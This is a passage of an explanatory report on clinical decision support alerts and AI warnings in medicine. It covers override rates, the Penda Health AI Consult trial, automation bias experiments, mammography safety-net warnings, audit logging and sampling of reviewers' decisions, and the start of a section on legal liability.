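Prescribers can point out faulty rules. In another intensive care study, a small number of prescribers used the override reason "inaccurate warning" selectively, and reviewers agreed with them on 40 of 48 allergy alerts. The same prescribers were wrong about all 15 interaction alerts, so someone should check each report before switching a rule off.

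Prescribers may also be more likely to follow alerts that closely fit the patient. At the Boston hospital, they overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, compared with more than 80% of every other type in the study. The researchers suggest this is because these alerts were the most specific to the patient. That is plausible, though an alert would also be easy to follow if it offered a simple alternative.

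The same hospital had refined its alerts for years, but the commercial record system it moved to in 2015 lacked those refinements, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. A hospital that changes its software will probably have to redo much of this work.

Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for interaction, kidney and age alerts where the flagged problem could harm patients, and soft stops for allergy and preferred-drug alerts. These categories seem too broad, and it makes more sense to choose hard stops rule by rule. In some hospitals more than 80% of interaction overrides were appropriate, so a hard stop on those alerts would mostly produce false blocks. Some allergy alerts concern life-threatening reactions, and about 30% of overrides of those alerts in the Boston study were inappropriate.

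Hospitals are often reluctant to switch alerts off. Baysari told Australian Pharmacist that her team struggled to find hospitals willing to go without interaction alerts for the study, because everyone assumed the alerts were a safety net. Her results suggest that those alerts were not, and she would not turn them on without smarter technology to select them.

### How far this applies to AI warnings

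Almost all of this evidence comes from fixed rules about drugs. The earlier arithmetic of false blocks applies fully to AI systems, and the override rate is a weak measure there too. Fatigue probably also applies, since clinicians have limited time whatever produces the warning, but the evidence is indirect. Some of the reviews that Ray and colleagues examined cover AI systems that predict sepsis or sudden deterioration, but they did not compare responses to those systems with responses to rules.

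The override rates for drug-safety alerts do not carry over to AI systems. An AI system that reads the notes could avoid many of the needless alerts that prescribers now dismiss, such as a warning about a blood thinner that the doctor is already stopping. But its mistakes could also be harder to predict. After seeing a rule a few times, a doctor learns which patients it gets wrong and can override it quickly and safely for them. If an AI system's errors follow no pattern that the doctor can see, a quick override is riskier and a careful one takes longer.

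The reviewer's situation also differs from that of the doctors in most of these studies, who had already chosen a drug and wanted to finish the order. The pharmacist in the warfarin case did not choose the drug, and her task is to judge the block, so she may give it more attention than a doctor gives a pop-up. But if most of the blocks she receives are false, she may start to lift them as automatically as doctors dismiss alerts.

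## What clinicians do when an AI system raises a warning

Doctors override many drug alerts because so many are wrong for the patient, but clinicians may not fully follow warnings even when most are right. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI Consult at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. AI Consult uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and plans during the visit. Experts rated 918 of 1,000 serious warnings as safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed fewer than 200 of the 1,000. Patients of clinicians who used the system did not do measurably better.

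### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor, treat most of Penda's patients. When a clinical officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the drug list, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied an almost identical version of the system at the same clinics. Green means no concern. Yellow is a flag, which lights up a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a soft stop, which produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can then leave the plan unchanged without giving a reason.

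Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow warning to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### Good advice, partly followed

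A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They rated the advice, then whether the clinician had followed it, and finally whether that decision was clinically justified.

| Question | Panel's answers |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely: 494. Mostly: 424. Neutral: 40. Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate: 31. Unsafe and inappropriate: 11 |
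| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully: 195. Partly: 573. Not at all: 232 |
| Was that decision justified? | Yes: 284. No: 716 |

The panel judged only the response to the warning, so the last row doesn't mean that 716 patients received the wrong treatment or came to harm.

At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned safe and appropriate advice, because only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or unsafe. Clinicians ignored only 232 warnings completely, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. Most likely, these clinicians followed part of the advice but left out something the panel considered important.

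Some of these clinicians may have had good reasons that the notes didn't show, such as an out-of-stock drug or a patient who couldn't pay for a test. The model could also miss reasons that were in the notes. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that AI Consult gave red warnings about injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

Advice can also be safe without being useful. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest were seldom wrong. A reminder to record a missing detail may be correct but make no difference to the patient. Some of the 918 sound warnings may therefore not have justified interrupting the clinician. The sample contains only red warnings, so it can't show how many dangers the model missed.

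### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, and death. The panel decided which events counted without knowing which group the patient was in.

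The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. It left out patients the researchers could not reach and those who had seen more than one clinical officer. The trial had also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival, so it provides little evidence about the patients for whom a warning might matter most.

The table compares the odds of each result with AI Consult to the odds without it. If the confidence interval includes 1, the trial can't establish whether AI Consult raised or lowered the odds.

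| Result | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

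Treatment failed for 102 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 without it (2.0%), but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The split between groups varied by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics treat sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect where people were treated. Within clinics, the estimates favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 sites, though each was very uncertain.

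News reports of a 23% fall in treatment failures are misleading, because the raw number of failures was slightly higher with AI Consult and the adjusted difference could be due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

One reason for the unclear result is the trial's size. The researchers planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Another researcher, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does.

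The control clinicians may also have been unusually good. Penda already audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback, and many of the control clinicians had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult. Anything they learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and they could copy its suggestions into the record. The panel judged diagnoses and treatment plans from those notes. When the researchers measured specific actions, such as prescribing antibiotics or starting treatment for high blood pressure, they found no clear improvement. Agweyu and colleagues consider the evidence of better care strong, but these results make it look weaker than the evidence of better notes.

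*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) strengthens that doubt. Health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed no significant increase in the detection of the conditions tested. A larger trial of AI Consult might still find a benefit, but better notes are weak evidence that it would.

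Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to AI Consult, which provides some reassurance about safety, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

### How Penda got clinicians to act on warnings

Korom and colleagues studied an earlier rollout, which ended four days before the trial began. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. The comparison covered 20,589 visits with AI Consult and 18,990 without it.

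Penda calculated how often a visit ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who saw the warnings and for those who did not, so displaying the warnings made almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the warnings, found them generally sound, and looked for reasons clinicians were not acting on them.

Some of the reasons were technical. The system had slowed down as more clinicians used it, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Staff also rewrote the model's instructions so that it stopped calling for tests the clinics didn't have.

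The timing of the warnings was another problem. Penda first considered checking the plan only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In early tests, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician completes it. Some clinicians still wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

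Penda also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others and used real cases in training sessions to show how a warning had improved care. It told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how these compared with their colleagues' rates, and many were surprised by their ranking.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the control group. Independent physicians also found fewer mistakes in the notes from visits with AI Consult. In the first month, these visits had 4.3% fewer treatment errors than visits without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the following seven weeks, they had 12.7% fewer. The published figures imply that, during those seven weeks, reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% of visits with it.

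The study can't show how much of this improvement came from coaching, because Penda fixed the software and clinicians gained practice over the same period. The ratings were also uncertain, since physicians who reviewed the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it.

The left-in-red rate is useful to measure but risky to use as a target, because clinicians can sometimes clear a warning by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment. Still, the colors carried some information. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment warning was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For decisions about tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the color. Hospitals should therefore check each type of warning separately, and clinicians should not treat a green mark as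 approval.

Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the control group barely changed. These clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that the model would not flag. Coaching did not reach everyone, and the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates got worse again toward the end.

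An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the first month of the rollout. AI Consult had produced several red warnings advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Penda could not determine whether anyone saw them, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably and the software did not record acknowledgments.

The later trial added no incentives to follow the warnings, so it is a better guide to what happens when a clinic only switches on such a system, but it may understate what the system could do with continued coaching. The earlier study included coaching and still found no clear benefit to patients. In a follow-up call about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

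### Following bad advice

Encouraging clinicians to follow warnings is dangerous if they also follow incorrect ones. The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians used it in 47% of visits, and that some skipped it when they felt confident. Advice that clinicians must request can't catch mistakes they make when they feel too confident to ask for it.

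In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used that version. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and some of that advice appeared in the final notes for 67 of them (58%). Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up found no injuries from the harmful advice.

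Clinicians may simply have kept to their original decisions, which would make them appear to prefer bad advice to good. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that the model had usually left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could "follow" such advice without changing anything, while following good advice usually meant changing the plan. This can't explain every case, because at least one clinician prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic after the model recommended it.

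Randomized trials offer clearer evidence of automation bias because researchers can insert errors deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice. One group saw correct advice throughout, while the other saw advice with serious errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Evidently, neither the training nor the freedom to ignore ChatGPT was enough to protect them from its errors.

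Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

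These drops may differ in size in ordinary practice, since a real system would probably be wrong less often. But rarer errors could be harder to notice, because a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions has less reason to doubt the next one.

Warnings from other AI models may help physicians deal with errors in AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three models from different families produced the rating. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence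 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Unlike the confidence score that the sample screen leaves out, this rating comes from other models. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the rating together, so it can't show which of them helped. The deliberate errors may also have been easier for other models to detect than the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, which similar models might share. And an incorrect traffic light could lead a physician to reject good advice.

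Physicians can fail to benefit from good advice in experiments too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

### Unsafe advice on sepsis treatment

Doctors in a simulated intensive care unit were much better at rejecting bad advice. Festor and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked doctors to choose doses of two treatments for a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their doses. They rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

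Deciding first probably helped the doctors, since each had a dose in mind to compare with the AI's. Intensive care doctors also set these doses often, so a dangerous one stands out. A physician who reads a plausible but wrong diagnosis in an unfamiliar case has nothing similar to compare it with.

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. But they didn't look longer at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. They seem to have recognized a bad dose from their own knowledge without investigating it, so they might have missed a subtler error that only the chart could expose.

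### A second look at breast scans

The most encouraging results come from Germany's breast-screening program, where two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) examines software with a "safety net" feature. If a radiologist reads a scan as normal but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, the software shows a warning and marks the suspicious area. The radiologist can then change the reading or keep it.

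The study covered 463,094 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group. The safety net produced a warning for 3,959 women in that group (1.5%). Radiologists accepted the warning for 1,077 of them, and the program called 541 of those women back for further tests. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 204 of them.

Radiologists rejected almost three quarters of the warnings, but about one in 19 warnings preceded a cancer diagnosis. The other radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers without the safety net, so not all of them can be attributed to it. Following up the women whose warnings were rejected would show how many cancers radiologists dismissed.

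Across the whole study, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they called back a similar share of women in both groups. These figures also reflect the software's labeling of some scans as normal. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, so the study was not randomized. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but some may remain. Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that fewer women die, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm.

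### When warnings helped

The German warnings were rarer than Penda's and easier to respond to. They appeared for 1.5% of women, while at Penda the first check of some part of the record came back red in up to 45% of visits. Each German warning marked a specific place to look, so a radiologist could check it quickly. At Penda, responding to a warning from AI Consult could mean asking more questions, ordering a test or changing a plan that the patient had already heard.

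The German program also reliably followed up accepted warnings. The radiologist discussed the case with other radiologists and, if they agreed, the patient had more tests. Nobody started treatment based on the AI's warning alone, which limited the harm from false warnings. In Nairobi, the clinical officer usually had to decide alone and within minutes.

Warnings had little effect when clinicians saw them too late, when the software was slow, or when nobody checked whether clinicians had acted on them. Penda improved clinicians' response by fixing these problems, but the effect on patients' health remains unproven. Judging by the automation-bias trials, a high rate of following warnings is good only if clinicians can still recognize the wrong ones. Penda's staff could reasonably push for a lower left-in-red rate because they had reviewed the warnings first. A hospital with less accurate warnings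 could do harm by copying Penda's coaching.

In the warfarin case, both the draft order and the block come from software, so automation bias could push the pharmacist toward accepting either one. The sepsis simulation somewhat supports having her record a provisional answer first, as the sample screen requires. But she has not examined the patient, so her first answer will be only as good as the facts on the screen and what the ward doctor tells her.

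## Recording decisions and checking that the review works

After the infant with low oxygen died, Penda could not tell whether anyone had seen the red warnings, because the software did not record acknowledgments. A hospital that reviews blocked recommendations needs records detailed enough for it to answer such questions about an individual patient. It also has to audit a sample of those records to learn how often its reviewers are wrong.

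### What the record must hold

Hospital record systems already log who opened which chart and when. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that these logs do not capture the use of AI models. They propose a standard called MedLog, in which software creates a record each time a model runs. Each record has nine fields, which cover technical details (such as the time), the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate work, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The software writes the first part of the record when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model fails.

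The record must include the output itself, because running the model again may give a different answer. Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in San Diego on a language model that answered questions about patients' sepsis care. The model's repeated answers about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when it was asked whether the patient had an infection.

Patient data can change too. A laboratory may correct a result, or a pending test may come back, so a link to the current chart could later show different data. The record should hold the values the pharmacist saw or a link to a fixed copy of them.

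MedLog centers on the model, so a hospital also has to record which rule fired and what the reviewer did. This table shows a record for the warfarin case, with invented times, versions and results.

| What to record | Entry for the warfarin case |
|---|---|
| **Recommendation** | Intravenous trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for 21 days. Full draft saved at 19:01. |
| **Patient data at the time** | Mechanical heart valve, on warfarin. INR 2.8 at 18:10, target 2.5 to 3.5. No bleeding. Low oxygen. Pneumocystis test pending. No known allergies; kidney function and potassium normal. |
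| **Versions** | Prescribing assistant 4.2; interaction rule 17, revision 6; review screen 3. |
| **Reason for the block** | Hard stop at 19:02 because the patient takes warfarin. The rule did not check the INR or the reason for treatment. |
| **Reviewer** | On-call pharmacist, staff number saved. She phoned the ward doctor at 19:10. |
| **What she saw** | Patient facts and alternatives before her provisional answer; the draft, the reason for the block and the draft's origin afterwards. She also opened the INR history. |
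| **Time taken** | Opened 19:05, provisional answer 19:09, final decision 19:16. |
| **Decision** | Provisional: lift with conditions. Final: the same, with daily INR tests and a review of the warfarin dose. |
| **Why** | "Suspected Pneumocystis with low oxygen. INR in range, no bleeding. Waiting is riskier than starting with monitoring." |
| **What happened next** | Ward doctor signed at 19:20. First dose 20:05. INR 3.1 at 06:30 the next day. |

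The pharmacist only has to enter her decision, its conditions and her reason. The software can fill in nearly everything else. Nobody should be able to rewrite an entry later, especially because it could become evidence in a legal claim. If she remembers another reason the next day, she can add it under that day's date.

Keeping every detail forever would be expensive. Noori and colleagues suggest saving full traces during pilots and after major updates, and sampling them at other times. That makes sense for a model's intermediate work, but the hospital should keep the basic record of every block. It also needs enough information about the recommendations it did not block to audit them later.

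### Whether the stated reasons are accurate

The recorded reason for an override is often the least reliable entry. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Riyadh hospitals chose no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and that 68% of the free-text entries were meaningless characters.

Requiring a reason does not solve this. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,243 pop-ups about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors had to accept the advice, give a reason for overriding it or choose "remind me next visit." They overrode 59.6% of the alerts. Some comments were useful, such as a note that the patient had reacted badly to the drug, but one was just "x." Doctors postponed another 14.6% of the alerts, possibly because that option did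 not require a reason.

Even a signed order may not reflect what the doctor decided. In four cases in this study, doctors appear to have signed a drug order from the pop-up by mistake, and the patients pointed out the error. Doctors also often took the recommended action outside the pop-up, so a log of clicks inside it would have missed much of its effect.

A clinician may also give an honest reason and then fail to follow through. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* compared the reasons for 338 appropriate overrides with the patients' charts. Prescribers had made only 21 of the 35 dose adjustments they promised. But when they chose "other" without explaining, the chart contained a possible reason in 70 of 80 cases, so a missing reason is weak evidence of a bad decision.

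The researchers counted an INR test as monitoring if the prescriber ordered it within three weeks. Three weeks is too long for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the risk of bleeding rises within days. In the warfarin case, the software should alert the ward doctor and the pharmacist if there is no INR result by the next morning.

Stated reasons can still help a hospital find faulty rules, as when prescribers chose "inaccurate warning" in the earlier example. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), prescribers gave that reason for only 1% of overrides in intensive care, and reviewers agreed with it for 21 of 30 dose alerts. But staff corrected the patient's allergy list after only one of the 48 allergy overrides, so most of the false warnings could return.

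### Measuring reviewers' mistakes

An audit has to sort each case into one of the four results described earlier. *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* (McCoy, Waitman and colleagues, 2012) divides responses to alerts the same way, into successes, failures to heed an alert, justified overrides and unintended adverse consequences.

A *JAMIA* study reported by HealthExec tested the framework on 487 alerts about drugs for patients with sudden kidney injury. Clinicians at first overrode 82% of the alerts, but they changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours. Experts considered only 17% of the responses inappropriate. Clinicians' first response to an alert was a poor guide to what they eventually did, so an audit should follow the patient's treatment for at least a day.

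Suppose a hospital randomly samples 400 completed reviews and experts find 60 wrong decisions. The error rate, p, is 60/400, or 15%. The Wilson interval shows how far chance in the sampling might have moved that figure. With n = 400 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 11.8% to 18.8%, or about 12% to 19%. The 60 mistakes might be divided like this:

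| | Reviewer upheld the block | Reviewer lifted the block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block right for the patient** | 60 (success) | 40 (failure to heed) | 100 |
| **False block** | 20 (unintended adverse consequence) | 280 (justified override) | 300 |

Here, 75% of the blocks were false. Reviewers wrongly upheld only 7% of those, but they wrongly lifted 40% of the correct blocks. Their overall error rate of 15% is less reassuring than it looks, because someone who lifted every block without reading it would be wrong only 25% of the time.

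The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the experts can also be wrong. In the kidney study, reviewers initially agreed on only 78% of the clinicians' responses. Competent pharmacists may therefore disagree about some of the 60 "wrong" decisions. Two experts should judge each case independently, using the data available at the time and without seeing the reviewer's decision or the patient's outcome. Cho and colleagues similarly did not tell their reviewers how often each prescriber overrode alerts. The hospital should report separately any cases on which the experts cannot agree.

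The audit should measure the time from the block to the decision and from the block to the patient's first dose. An average can hide dangerous delays, so the hospital should also report how many cases exceeded their time limit, with nights and weekends shown separately.

It should also compare these results between groups of patients. In Bern, Switzerland, Noori and colleagues logged predictions from BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. They measured how well it separated patients who would deteriorate from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For circulatory failure, it scored 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it scored 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 or older.

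Small groups make such comparisons unreliable. The gap between the sexes in Bern briefly became large enough to trigger a statistical warning, but Noori and colleagues think small numbers probably caused it. If only 40 of the 400 sampled reviews concerned one group and 6 of those 40 were wrong, the error rate would again be 15%, but the interval would run from 7% to 29%. The hospital would need to sample more cases from that group or combine several months of data.

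### Sampling what the software let through

An audit of blocked recommendations cannot find harmful ones that were never blocked. BEACON's records show how a system can miss danger without anyone noticing. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last blood test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. The lower score could look reassuring when the data were just old.

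Ordinary rules can fail silently too. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving the way a patient receives a drug, such as by mouth or through the skin. Some produced needless alerts, and others blocked alerts that should have appeared.

Finding rare failures takes a large sample. In the earlier example, a check blocks 585 of 10,000 recommendations and lets through 9,415, of which 10 are harmful. If an auditor samples 400 of the 9,415 at random, there is about a 65% chance of finding no harmful ones. In that case, the Wilson interval for the harmful share is 0% to 0.95%, so the auditor could not rule out that about 90 harmful recommendations got through, as many as the check caught.

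The hospital can improve its chances of finding harm by sampling more heavily where harm is likely, such as among orders for warfarin or cases just below the threshold for a block. It can also search for signs of harm, such as the use of vitamin K to reverse warfarin. It still needs to sample some cases at random, because the worst failures may be among cases nobody thought to check.

The hospital must then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 415 of the allowed recommendations involve high-risk drugs and 9,000 do not. An auditor samples 200 from each group and finds four harmful ones, all in the high-risk group. The harmful rate is 1% in the combined sample and 2% in the high-risk sample. But 2% of 415 is only about eight recommendations, so the best estimate of the harmful rate across all 9,415 is about 0.09%.

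### Signs that review has become nominal

A review is nominal when someone approves or rejects cases without judging them. One sign is that reviewers almost always make the same decision. If pharmacists lift 99% of the 585 blocks in the example, they uphold only about 6. Since 90 of the blocks are correct, they must be letting through at least 84 harmful recommendations. But if only 5 of the blocks were correct, lifting 99% could be right. To interpret the rate at which reviewers lift blocks, the hospital has to know how many blocks are correct.

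Decisions made in seconds are another warning sign, because nobody can read the sample screen that fast. But a fast decision may be reasonable if the pharmacist had already discussed the patient by phone, or if the software blocked a repeat of an order she reviewed that morning. A long review does not prove that she was careful either, since she may have left the screen open while dealing with another patient.

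If the pharmacist records identical reasons for many cases, she may be pasting text, or the same faulty rule may keep firing. If her final answer never differs from her provisional one, she may be ignoring the draft and the reason for the block, or her first judgments may be good. If she never escalates a case, the cases may be easy, she may be reluctant to wake a senior doctor, or she may not recognize difficult cases.

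An ignored alert doesn't prove that the clinician was inattentive. Noori and colleagues logged the use of a model that monitors tetanus patients in a Vietnamese hospital. The software counted an alert as "ignored" when the clinician did not interact with it. Clinicians ignored more alerts about the sickest patients, perhaps because the danger was already obvious. Their immediate judgments could also be wrong. For one patient, they dismissed or marked as uncertain five alerts that appeared in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade.

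A better test is to have a second pharmacist review a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision. The hospital can also put invented cases with known answers in the queue. These must not be able to produce real orders, and there should be few of them because each takes time from a real patient.

### Finding faulty rules and acting on the results

Testing a rule before use is not enough. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, which found that faults in decision support were widespread and that hospitals' checks often failed to catch them before users did.

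A few rules can cause a large share of overrides. A team at Mayo Clinic screened about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode one of the 11, about suicidal thoughts, 98% of the time. An override rate that high is a reason to investigate the alert, but switching it off on that basis alone could be dangerous.

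Overrides of another alert, about infection precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. The team found no error in the software. Mayo had recently ended universal masking, and the alert was interrupting nurses who saw the task as the infection-control staff's job. Clinicians had to explain this to the team, because the logs showed only that overrides had increased. The team recommended sending the alert silently to the infection-control staff instead.

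Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained clinicians to improve its alerts in a program called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes the program's ten-step process. Participants examine an alert's logic, history and use, read a random sample of cases and override comments, and ask the people who see the alert most often what is wrong with it. They then check the medical evidence and discuss possible changes with the staff affected. They make only a few changes at a time, test them, and keep the old version so they can restore it if needed. *Why do users override alerts?* explores using a language model to summarize override comments, which could shorten part of this work.

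Clickbusters reviewed 84 alerts and reduced the number that fired each week by 15.43%. VUMC's own news report (2022) wrongly describes all 71,227 of the weekly alerts removed as "interruptive". Only 42,982 of the original weekly alerts were interruptive, so at least 28,245 of those removed must have been non-interruptive. The reduction doesn't show whether patients were safer, so a hospital should check that it hasn't removed useful warnings.

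Each type of finding needs a named person with the power to act on it.

| What the audit finds | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| One rule causes many false blocks | The rule's owner | Add a condition, such as the INR, then test the new version |
| Pharmacists wrongly lift more correct blocks at night | The pharmacy manager | Add staff or move some cases to another reviewer |
| The software lets harmful recommendations through | The rule's owner and the patient-safety lead | Extend the check and look for other patients at risk |
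| A model update increases harmful proposals | The hospital's AI lead and the supplier | Restore the earlier version or limit what the model may propose |
| Harm continues, or nobody can explain it | A senior clinician with authority to act that day | Switch the system off |

In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already watching the patient closely, so the hospital stopped sending alarms during that hour. This also hid some correct warnings, because the share of alarms in that hour was similar for patients who later deteriorated and those who did not. The hospital should use its logs to check whether doctors now respond later to patients whose correct warnings were hidden.

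It helps to set limits before the audit begins. If the hospital had set a limit of 10% wrong decisions, the interval of 12% to 19% would be a clear reason to act. A death or a serious near miss may justify acting without waiting for a larger sample.

The hospital must also decide in advance which parts of the software to switch off when a check is faulty. If it switches off only the check, the prescribing assistant's proposals will reach doctors with less protection. It should also pause the assistant's drug proposals and have doctors write the orders themselves, with the usual pharmacy checks, until the software is safe to use again.

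## Who is liable under current law

A patient cannot sue an AI system, because the law does not recognize it as a person. Anyone harmed after the review of a blocked recommendation has to claim against the hospital, the clinicians or the companies that supplied the software.

The usual claim is negligence, which requires the patient to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and caused the injury. In a separate product liability claim against a manufacturer, the patient must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but usually not that anyone was careless. That would help a patient harmed by faulty software, but legal systems disagree about whether software is a product.

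Courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* observes that without a body of English decisions, doctors, NHS trusts and manufacturers do not know what standard they will have to meet. Lawyers have to apply older rules to new facts, and their conclusions are predictions until a court tests them.

### The reviewer's duty in England

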